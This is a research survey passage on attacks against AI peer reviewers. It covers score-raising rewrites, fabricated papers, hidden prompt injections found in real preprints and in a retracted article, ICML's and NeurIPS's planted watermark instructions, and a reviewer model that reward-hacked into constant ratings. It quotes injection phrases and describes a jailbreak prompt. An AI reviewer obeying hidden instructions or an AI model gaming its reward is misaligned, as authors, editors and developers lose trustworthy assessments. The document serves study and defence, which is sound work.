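A larger search budget may make the attack more effective. The researchers picked one paper on which the attack had failed and searched with about 17 times the budget. Its score rose by about 1 point on top of an earlier gain of 0.5. One selected paper isn't enough to estimate the effect of a larger budget in general, but if the pattern holds, authors with more computing power would have an advantage.

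### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann and colleagues tested a cruder method that they call paper laundering. They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked for an improved version in a single step, which cost about $0.25. They tested 60 ICLR 2026 papers with four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and the rise was significant in nearly all 24 combinations. One of the four prompts told the rewriting model to jailbreak the reviewer, so the average includes more than the effect of ordinary rewriting.

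Baumann and colleagues also found that some of the rewriting model's changes went beyond style, adding interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, point out that the prompts didn't restrict the model to cosmetic edits. They ran a test with that restriction on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the main computational linguistics conferences. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, reviewed each paper, edited it in response and repeated this ten times, while a second check blocked edits outside a list of permitted types.

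They also had the model review unedited papers ten times, which shows how often scores change by themselves. The results for the overall score were:

| What the editing model could do | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (repeat reviews of the same text) | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Improve the paper, with no explicit ban on deeper changes | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
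| Anything, including inventing evidence | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |

The headline result is that scores rose for 36% of papers, but they also rose for 27% with no edits. Across all papers, only the cosmetic setting had an effect that met the researchers' strict significance threshold (p < 0.001), and that effect was small. It was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, 42.4% of which scored higher with edits, compared with 25.6% without.

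The prompt modelled on Baumann and colleagues' prompt had no reliable effect. That could be because Hatzel and colleagues removed the instructions that invited deeper changes, or because their reviewer was a different and weaker model. They didn't test whether edits made to raise one reviewer's scores would also raise another's.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), a change of presentation turned a criticism into praise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a paper 3 out of 10, partly because it used "only two datasets". An edited version with the same datasets, methods and numbers called the two datasets "complementary data regimes". The reviewer repeated that phrase as a strength and raised the score to 6. The example was chosen to illustrate the attack, so it doesn't show how often such edits work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an attack with a 75.1% success rate and an average gain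 of 1.21 points across three reviewer models. Changes to the discussion and to the comparison with earlier work were especially effective, and criticisms of limitations sometimes disappeared even though the limitations remained.

Smaller edits can also work. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), subtle changes to the text of a long paper raised scores and reduced the number of negative comments, though scores for originality and clarity changed less. The *Arms Race* survey also cites PaperGuard, a benchmark in which altering only the figures changed reviewers' scores.

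### Fabricated papers

Hatzel and colleagues found that allowing an editing model to invent evidence raised scores less than cosmetic editing did. This is weak evidence that fabrication doesn't work, because the model rarely invented any. It mostly added methodological detail, which may have contradicted the rest of the paper.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write complete machine-learning papers without running any experiments. The system invented the results, drew figures from them and wrote the text around them. For each strategy, it produced four papers on each of 25 topics, with no feedback from the reviewers.

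Three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They used two acceptance thresholds, both set on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. The stricter one, 7 out of 10, came closest to reproducing ICLR's acceptance rate of 32%. Papers at or above the looser one, 6.67, had at least an estimated 50% chance that human reviewers would accept them. GPT-5 also checked whether each review raised a concern about the paper's integrity. The results were:

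| Strategy | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large gains over earlier methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a concealed error | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
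| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter threshold, every strategy did at least as well as real submissions would. The widely quoted figure of 82% comes from the looser threshold. The two thresholds differ by one point from one of the three reviewers, so many of the fabricated papers scored right at the boundary. The most successful strategy was to claim implausibly good results, which should make a reviewer more suspicious.

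Reviewers often raised an integrity concern and still gave an accepting score. Depending on the strategy, o3 gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, though it rejected most of them with five of the six strategies. The range for o4-mini was 50% to 100%, but it flagged only 2% to 8% of papers, so these percentages are based on only a few cases.

Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted. This would catch some fabrications, but many of the accepted papers had no flag. Even if the conference rejected every flagged paper, about a quarter or more of the papers claiming very large gains would still pass the stricter threshold.

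Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication helped little. On a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, adding this task to the review prompt raised the share of papers with an integrity concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share accepted at the stricter threshold from 28% to 44%. These acceptance rates appear to include both real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. The flags were also inaccurate. With this prompt, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 flagged none of the fabricated papers. When o3 was asked only to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones.

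These reviewers saw only the manuscript. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that if an author made up every ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes), the text would not reveal it. The report recommends reviewers that can read the code and the result files. An author would then have to fabricate code and data consistent with the claims, which is harder, especially if the reviewer can run the code. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested could read submitted code, but nobody seems to have tried such agents on fabricated papers.

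### Ordinary editing and manipulation

Fabrication is misconduct at any conference, but rewriting is harder to classify. The ICML 2026 call for papers allowed authors to use language models in writing and research, and banned hidden instructions. Baumann and colleagues note that an author who launders a paper and discloses the use of AI therefore breaks no rule. ICML also gave authors access to a Google tool that provided AI feedback before the deadline, so the conference encouraged them to revise in response to a model's comments.

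One objection is that rewriting simply improves the paper. Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering happens without human oversight, adds no experiments and aims at the AI reviewer's preferences. But a conference can't tell from the finished paper whether a human oversaw the rewriting or whether it was meant to suit an AI reviewer.

The study of abstracts offers better evidence. Successful attacks raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, although the experiments were the same. Fluency, measured automatically, didn't improve, and the rewriting strategy made abstracts slightly less fluent. Easier reading therefore probably doesn't explain the higher scores.

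Part of the rise in scores could be legitimate. The reviewing form defines soundness partly as whether the evidence supports the central claims, so a more accurate abstract might deserve a higher score. The rewriting strategy's instructions forbade hype and unsupported claims, and a careful co-author could have followed them. Accuracy is a less plausible explanation for why overclaiming also raised scores, although even that prompt told the model to stay credible.

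An author departs most clearly from ordinary editing by generating 20 versions and submitting the one that the AI reviewer scores highest. A training process that rewards high reviewer scores does the same thing on a much larger scale.

Rewriting papers to raise their scores also affects authors who don't do it. When a conference has limited places, higher scores for rewritten papers push others below the cut-off. If everyone rewrites, the advantage shrinks but the papers become more alike. Baumann and colleagues found that the average similarity of the abstracts and introductions of their 60 papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting, where 1 means identical.

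### Whether humans would be fooled too

The study of rewritten abstracts defines its attack as a rewrite that expert human reviewers would score about the same as the original. The researchers didn't check this with human reviewers, relying instead on leaving the rest of the paper unchanged. Baumann and colleagues, Hatzel and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers either, so their results can't show that people would resist the same changes.

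Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers are harder to manipulate as a group because their errors differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. One rewriting method, by contrast, raises scores from several models. Their argument is plausible for odd preferences about wording, but a bold claim or a confident tone could sway most human reviewers in the same direction.

Hatzel and colleagues suggest having human reviewers assess the original and edited versions of a large number of papers. The same person can't fairly judge both versions of a paper, so separate groups would have to read them. Human reviewers disagree so much that an effect of half a point would be hard to detect without many papers.

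A manipulated abstract could also affect human editors indirectly, if they read the inflated AI review. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* warns that such reviews could shift some editorial recommendations from rejection towards acceptance, but the researchers ran no experiment with editors. The closest evidence comes from the AAAI-26 survey, in which some committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, and from ICLR 2024, where papers with an AI-assisted review had a slightly higher acceptance rate. Neither tested manipulated papers.

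After the rewriting and meaning-preserving attacks, the eight scores for a paper also tended to be closer together. An editor who saw several AI reviews with nearly the same inflated score might reasonably trust them more.

### Why removing hidden text doesn't help

Defences against hidden instructions look for text a person can't see or for sentences that address the model. A rewritten abstract contains neither, so converting the paper to page images leaves it unchanged, and comparing the visible page with the stored text finds no difference. A detector of machine-written text might flag the new abstract, but it would also flag abstracts by honest authors who used a language model to polish their English.

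A conference could stop the easiest version of the attack by hiding the abstract from the AI reviewer. But authors could then rewrite the introduction instead, and the laundering experiments changed the whole paper. Using several models might also help, since attacks optimised against one model succeeded less often, though still sometimes, against others.

Baumann and colleagues propose that conferences test any AI reviewer against rewriting before using it. An organiser could rewrite a sample of old submissions, have the system review both versions, and compare the change in score with the change from reviewing the same paper twice. This would show how many decisions near the cut-off depend on wording, though it wouldn't catch individual authors who rewrite their papers to raise their scores.

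## Hidden instructions found in real papers and planted by conferences

Researchers altered papers for the attack experiments. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their own papers to get better reviews. In 2026, two large conferences hid text in submissions to catch reviewers who used language models against the rules.

### The known cases

In November 2024, Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, suggested on social media that authors who got harsh reviews from language models consider hiding "some extra guidance for the LLM in your paper". The trend may have started with this post, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in statmodeling's *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, traces the idea to the same post and to *Are We There Yet?*, which Ye and colleagues released a few weeks later. Gelman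 thinks Lorraine and Ye's group were exposing a weakness in language-model reviewing, not trying to cheat.

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints on arXiv. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long and appeared in white or extremely small type.

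Ten days later, *Nature* reported 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. That doesn't mean the practice had spread, because Nikkei Asia had counted only the lead authors' institutions. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers, in a search on 7 July 2025. The three counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Lin sorted the instructions by what they asked for:

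| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| A positive review, in some cases with no negatives | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept, citing the paper's contributions, rigour and novelty | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| A detailed outline, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention | 3 |

Most of these authors used the kind of blunt command that barely changed GPT-5's scores when Zhou and colleagues tested it. Only three used longer instructions that read like reviewing guidance.

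The dates are consistent with the use of hidden instructions starting in late 2024. Six of Lin's 18 papers first appeared on arXiv before November 2024, but Lin lists the second or third version of each, so their authors could have added the instruction later. Half of the 18 first appeared in May or June 2025.

Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers. In October 2026, however, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal, published an article with hidden instructions that included phrases such as "avoid mentioning any negative aspects". Jones (2026), in *‘Write a Positive Review’*, reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, raised the alarm on LinkedIn.

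Taylor & Francis announced on 19 November that it had retracted the article. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the instruction was in the data availability statement. The five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had hidden it in the revised manuscript. It was therefore probably aimed at whoever checked the revision, though no published account shows that a language model ever read it. Arsel also blamed the publisher, saying its copy-editors should have caught the text.

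Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates suspect papers, found another hidden instruction in a paper on SSRN, a preprint server. It was inside a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the instruction was to write a "balanced but ultimately good review", which would look less suspicious than unbroken praise. The journal version of the paper doesn't contain the text.

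### Were the instructions a trap?

Some authors defended the practice. A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the preprints told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The professor argued that many conferences ban AI reviewing, and that an instruction normally readable only by a machine is a check on reviewers who break the ban.

The grievance behind this defence is often real. In APA Blog's *llm usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025), an author who hides instructions describes being rejected after receiving a review that the author believed was written entirely by a machine. The other two reviewers had leaned towards acceptance, the suspected reviewer didn't answer follow-up questions, and the editors didn't bring in a replacement. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had received a review that still contained a chatbot's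 offer of a "revised version of your review". Poisot at first thought the hidden instructions were brilliant.

An instruction to write a positive review is a poor trap for reviewers who use language models. A reviewer who falls for it returns a favourable review that looks like any other, so the author can't tell that a model wrote it and has no evidence to send to the organisers. Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 instructions that Lin collected favoured the author. An author who only wanted protection from machine-written reviews could also have told the model to refuse.

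Lin classifies the hidden instructions as a "questionable research practice", a category that doesn't require proof of intent and is less serious than fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Lin doesn't call every case deliberate fraud. The wording was nearly identical across many papers, which suggests that authors copied it from one another, perhaps without much thought.

ICML, which also banned reviewers from using language models for its 2025 conference, took a stricter position. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the organisers called hidden text intended to win a favourable review scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer also broke the rules. They compared it to bribery, since an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They accepted hidden text that only detects whether a reviewer is using a language model.

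An associate professor at KAIST who had co-written one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw it from ICML. KAIST said that it had been unaware of the practice, didn't tolerate it and would write guidelines on the use of AI. The Stevens Institute of Technology told Wu (2025, *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*) that it was reviewing a case under its policies. Columbia, Michigan and New York University either didn't answer or didn't say whether the practice broke their rules.

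It isn't always clear which author is responsible. A co-author of two of the papers, at Dalhousie University in Canada, told Gelman that a colleague had inserted the text without his knowledge.

### What the searches can miss

The searches so far have mostly looked for known phrases. Lin ran a search restricted to arXiv for wording such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW", Gelman also searched for keywords, and Brown searched Google Scholar and then looked for the word "Ignore" in the PDF. Such searches find only papers that the search engine has indexed and that use wording the searcher thought of. They may also make the instructions look more alike than they are, because a search for a stock phrase returns papers that contain it.

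Lin searched SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv and found no hidden instructions. Lin suggests that the practice may have been confined to arXiv, or that it depends on the skills and habits of computer scientists. Brown later found hidden instructions on SSRN, so the practice hasn't stayed on arXiv.

The larger gap is that authors need the hidden text only while a paper is under review, so they can put it in the confidential submission and leave it out of the public version. The 18 known papers probably come from authors who forgot or didn't bother to remove it. Gelman noticed that some authors had replaced their arXiv papers with clean versions after the news reports, but arXiv keeps the old versions.

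A more thorough scan is technically feasible. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) examined the source files of 100,000 arXiv submissions, over 1.2 terabytes, for passwords and other information authors had left in by mistake. A similar scan could look for commands that turn text white or shrink it to a tenth of a point, two of the signs Gelman lists. It would find instructions in unfamiliar wording, but it would also flag harmless white text, such as labels on a dark figure, and miss instructions in papers whose authors had cleaned their source files.

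Only the conferences have the files that reviewers received. Gelman urged NeurIPS and ICML to search their old submissions and report how many contained hidden instructions and when these first appeared. Neither seems to have published such a count, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common the practice is.

### ICML 2026 turns the method on reviewers

In July 2025, Rui Ye, lead author of *Are We There Yet?*, told Wu that the simplest solution was harsher penalties for reviewers who use AI. If nobody used it, hidden instructions would have no effect. ICML tried something similar the following year, using hidden text to identify reviewers who used AI.

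In November 2025 ICML's organisers asked a random sample of 500 past reviewers about two possible policies on using language models in reviewing, and 74 answered, according to argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post critical of the exercise. The answers were divided, so ICML adopted both policies. Policy A banned any use of language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish the review.

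Reviewers could choose Policy A or Policy B, or accept either. Nobody who strongly preferred B had to work under A. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own account, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress that everyone under Policy A had explicitly agreed to it.

ICML then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and copied out the answer would probably submit a review containing both. The results were:

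| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Policy A reviews flagged | 795 (about 1% of all reviews) |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers with more than half of their reviews flagged | 51 |
| Flagged reviewers who were the designated reviewer for a submission | 398 |
| Submissions rejected as a result | 497 (about 2% of all submissions) |

The penalty worked through ICML's reciprocity rule, under which each paper must have a qualified author nominated to review other people's papers. If that author broke Policy A, ICML rejected the paper. The other 108 flagged reviewers weren't filling this role for an active submission, so ICML had no paper to reject. ICML deleted all the flagged reviews. It also removed the 51 worst offenders from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

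The papers were rejected because their nominated authors had broken the rules while reviewing other papers, so the penalty also fell on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. Deleting reviews also left some area chairs looking for replacements.

### How ICML limited false accusations

ICML didn't use a general detector of machine-written text such as Pangram's. If 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, ICML had about 80,000 reviews. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could have wrongly flagged up to 80 of them if people had written them all.

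The planted phrases make a coincidence far less likely. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. The chance that a human review matches by accident depends on how many dictionary phrases it happens to contain. If a review contains k of them, the chance that the two drawn for its paper are both among them is

k(k − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

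For a review that contains ten dictionary phrases, this comes to about 1 in 320 million. Even if all 80,000 reviews contained ten, the chance of one or more false flags would be about 1 in 4,000. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any Policy A review. This is a family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across a whole set of tests.

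The calculation doesn't require any assumption about how people write reviews, because the organisers draw the phrases at random. A reviewer who uses many stock phrases will include more of the dictionary in a review, but still can't know which two phrases belong to a particular paper.

The method comes from earlier work by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*. Their hidden instructions told a model to include invented citations, technical terms or set opening sentences in its review. When they tested the method on 38,050 human-written ICLR reviews, it wrongly flagged none. They also report that it survived three ways of evading it: having a second model paraphrase the review, asking a model to look for hidden text, and removing the paper's last page, where the instruction normally sits. In the third test, however, the researchers had moved the instruction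 to another page, so a reviewer who removed that page would still have escaped detection.

A reviewer could also be wrongly accused after noticing the hidden text and quoting it in the review as a suspected attack by the authors. ICML had a person check every flagged review for this. Neither this check nor the safeguard against coincidence measures how much a reviewer relied on the model, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

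### What the flagged reviews show

The ICML result is good evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory. Reviewers chose their own chatbots and prompts, and in 795 cases the model received and followed the hidden instruction and the reviewer submitted the result without removing the phrases. An instruction hidden by an author would have reached the model in the same way.

The same models might not have raised a paper's score on request. They may follow a small, harmless request to include two phrases more readily than a command to praise the paper. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mostly ignored that command.

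The result also does not show how often models obey in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many Policy A reviewers uploaded a PDF and got a review without the phrases. As a rough guide, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in the organisers' own tests shortly before the submission deadline, though the rate may have depended on how the software read the PDF. The reviews under Policy B could have provided another estimate, since the hidden text was in every paper, but the organisers published no figures for them.

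The 795 figure is a lower bound on undeclared use. If every Policy A reviewer who used a model had uploaded the PDF and copied the answer, and models followed the hidden instructions 80% of the time, the true number would be about 1,000. But many reviewers could have used a model and kept the phrases out of their reviews by rewriting the output, noticing and removing the phrases, deleting the hidden text or pasting in only part of the paper. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers say the method may catch only the most careless cases.

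The 1% figure also understates the rate among Policy A reviewers, because it divides Policy A violations by all reviews, including those under Policy B. ICML didn't publish the number of Policy A reviews. On the other hand, Policy A reviewers had chosen or accepted a ban on model use, and were probably less inclined to use a model than the average reviewer. This makes 1% hard to compare with Emi's estimate of 21% for ICLR 2026, which had no such ban. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions the two figures together.

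The argmin post argues that the operation was absurd because ICML based its policies on 74 survey answers and had people check hundreds of reviews by hand, all to protect a process that accepts papers almost at random. It also predicts that reviewers will remove the watermark next year. That is plausible, though publicity in 2026 didn't stop hundreds of people from getting caught. The small survey matters less than it might seem, because the reviewers had each agreed to the rule they broke.

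### NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS used a similar method a few months later. Its rules forbid reviewers from uploading submissions to AI chatbots, because that breaches confidentiality, but allow them to use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers hid instructions in papers for a model to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper".

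Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word to review them, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed the authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper, then withdrew the flag after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Other reviewers may have penalised honest authors in the same way without discovering the mistake.

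Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own submission. She called hidden text a poor mechanism that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review.

The organising committee replied that it was answering every reviewer who noticed the text and telling them not to penalise individual papers. It declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, defended the approach as "viable and feasible" and said researchers had given it overwhelming support.

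The committee's reply doesn't fully answer Auer, because it helps only reviewers who ask. Telling all reviewers in advance would protect the authors, but it would also warn the reviewers the hidden instructions are meant to catch. That drawback seems acceptable, since ICML still caught 506 reviewers with a method that was publicly known.

Without details, it's also unclear whether ICML's guarantee against false accusations applies to NeurIPS. That guarantee depends on drawing each paper's phrases at random from a very large set. Any reviewer might write "the claims of the paper". If the papers Atito saw shared their phrases as well as the wording of the instruction, a match would be much weaker evidence, and a reviewer who found the text once would know what to delete from every review.

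### Current rules

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any interference with the reviewing process, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, list prompt injection among the violations. The conference may reject every paper by anyone listed as an author on the offending one, even someone who didn't know about the hidden text. A senior researcher in the position of the Dalhousie co-author could lose all of that year's ICML submissions. Agarwal and colleagues want the penalty to make group leaders check what their groups submit.

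The conferences differ more over how reviewers may use language models. ICML 2026 applied Policy B only to papers whose authors had consented to it. NeurIPS 2026 banned reviewers from uploading submissions to chatbots, except in its own experiment with AI help for reviewers. ICLR 2026 required only that reviewers disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for their reviews.

Journals are just as divided over AI in peer review. As of July 2025, Elsevier and Cell Press banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use with disclosure. Lin cites a 2024 study of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Some rules now cover both authors and reviewers. In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted new guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts and restrict the use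 of AI.

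## Using reviewer scores to select and train AI researchers

Some developers use AI reviewers to score papers written by other AI systems. They can use the scores to measure whether those systems are improving, to pick the best of many papers, or as the reward that trains the systems to write them. The reviewer's errors distort the results more with each of these uses. Measurement only reproduces the errors, but selection favors papers that the reviewer overrates, and training teaches a model to write such papers.

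### Measuring progress

Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer mainly to evaluate The AI Scientist. They ran The AI Scientist on a series of language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and had the Automated Reviewer score the resulting papers. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when The AI Scientist could try more experiments per paper, although the averages in that test stayed between about 3.2 and 4.0 out of 10. Lu and colleagues conclude that future versions will be substantially more capable.

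Newer models write better code, so some of the rise in scores is probably real, but its size is harder to trust. Newer models also write more fluently, and in *LLM-REVal* rephrasing alone raised a paper's score by a quarter of a point. Lu and colleagues validated the Automated Reviewer by comparing its accept and reject verdicts with decisions on human-written papers. That comparison doesn't show whether people would find an AI-written paper that scores 4 noticeably better than one that scores 3.

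With the organisers' consent, they also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed negative results. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it.

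The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would be about a 22% chance that at most one was accepted. The result is therefore consistent with both a system that writes typical workshop papers and one that writes much weaker ones.

Lu and colleagues also filtered the system's output by hand at each stage and, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), submitted the three papers they considered best. As they argue, the same papers would have existed without the filtering, at a higher total cost, but the success rate of one in three applies only to the papers they picked. The rate for everything the system wrote is presumably lower. The team had agreed to withdraw any paper that passed. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful one,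 but Sakana AI notes that it never went through a meta-review and could in theory have failed there. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

The Automated Reviewer also puts papers from recent models near the borderline for a workshop, so the two measurements agree on the level the system has reached. But the workshop reviewers saw papers from only one version of The AI Scientist, so their scores can't confirm the trend across models. Testing the trend would require sending papers from older and newer models to the same blind reviewers.

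### Picking the best of many papers

The AI Scientist already uses language models to choose between its own attempts. At the end of each experimental stage, a model picks the most promising version of the code, and the next stage starts from that version. An AI reviewer could choose between finished papers in the same way, for a dollar or less per paper.

How much this helps depends on how well the scores track quality. Suppose that both follow a bell curve across a system's papers, with a correlation of r. If the system writes n papers and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected quality of that paper, in standard deviations above the system's average, is

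gain = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Papers written | m(n) | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.49 |

With 100 papers, the chosen paper is on average about as good as the system's 89th-percentile paper if the correlation is 0.5, and its 65th-percentile paper if the correlation is 0.15. Improving the reviewer helps more than generating more papers. At a correlation of 0.15, going from 10 papers to 1,000 adds 0.26 standard deviations to the chosen paper's average quality, while raising the correlation to 0.5 with only 10 papers adds 0.54.

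Real reviewers fall across this range. Akella and colleagues found correlations of about 0.15 at best when models read only the abstract, and Guo found 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5's percentile estimates. Both figures describe agreement with human scores, which are a noisy measure of quality. They also come from papers by many authors. Papers from a single system are probably more alike, and so harder to rank.

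The formula also assumes that the reviewer's scores vary enough to rank the papers. If a reviewer gives one score to the half of the papers it considers better and a lower score to the rest, picking at random from the upper half gains only 0.8 × r, or 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5, however many papers the system writes. Some of the newest models separate papers even less. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of Guo's 24 papers the same rating, so its ratings give almost no basis for selection unless the developer asks for percentiles instead.

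### What rewriting does to selection

Wording can raise a score without any change in the research. If it raised every paper's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, although comparisons with a fixed threshold or an older system would be misleading. The ranking suffers when some papers gain more than others. Let w be the standard deviation of the wording effect, measured in standard deviations of the original score, and suppose that the effect has nothing to do with quality. The correlation between score and quality then falls from r to r / √(1 + w²). For the best of 100 papers and an original correlation of 0.5, this gives:

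| w | Correlation | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 3.55 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 5.61 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 7.93 | 0.40 |

The winning paper's score keeps rising while its quality falls back towards the average, so a developer who saw only the scores would think that selection was improving.

The experiments with rephrased abstracts suggest a w below 1 for that attack alone. Rephrasing succeeded on about 38% of rejected papers and added 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer. If the other papers' scores didn't change, the effect of rephrasing has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the reviewer's original scores have a standard deviation of one point, the gain from picking the best of 100 papers falls from 1.25 to about 1.06.

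That loss is modest, but it comes from changing only the abstract. At the other extreme, a system could spend its whole budget on 100 versions of one paper and pick the highest-scoring one, which would raise the score without improving the research. A new abstract costs a few cents, while a new experiment can take hours of computing, so a developer who selects only by score has a strong incentive to spend the budget on wording.

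### Training reviewers to match people

Training optimizes a reviewer score more strongly than other uses do, because the model itself changes to raise the score. Most of the published work trains reviewers to match human reviews. Of the four systems that Wu and colleagues' survey lists under reinforcement learning, only CycleResearcher trains a model to write papers.

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to read a paper along with related literature from arXiv and return a review and a rating. Part of the reward depends on the gap between the model's rating ŝ and the average human rating s:

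closeness = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

An exact match earns 1, and the constant σ sets how fast the reward falls with distance. With σ = 1, for example, a rating that is one point off earns 0.61 and a rating two points off earns 0.14. The full reward is

reward = 0.5 × clip(α × closeness − β × missing parts, 0, 1) + 0.5 × judge

where "clip" keeps the first term between 0 and 1, α and β are weights, and "missing parts" counts required elements that the output lacks. The judge is another language model, which compares the review with a reference based on human reviews and returns 1 if it prefers the new one and 0 otherwise.

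When Zeng and colleagues started reinforcement learning without first training the model on existing reviews, it gave nearly every paper a rating of about 6. Human averages in the training data were mostly between 5 and 6, so this was a sensible way to earn reward. With σ = 1, a constant 5.5 would earn at least 0.88 on every paper in that range. They fixed the problem by training on reviews first and showing the model more papers with extreme ratings. When they removed the judge in another test, the written reviews were no better than before reinforcement learning, so rewarding a model for matching human scores evidently doesn't teach it to criticise.

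The full version raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.335 to 0.634 on 472 ICLR 2025 papers, but the typical error fell only from about 1.7 points to 1.6. Zeng and colleagues chose test papers spread evenly over the rating scale, which makes ranking easier than at a real conference, where most papers score near the middle. Llama-3.3-70B graded the text of the reviews, and the researchers report no human grading.

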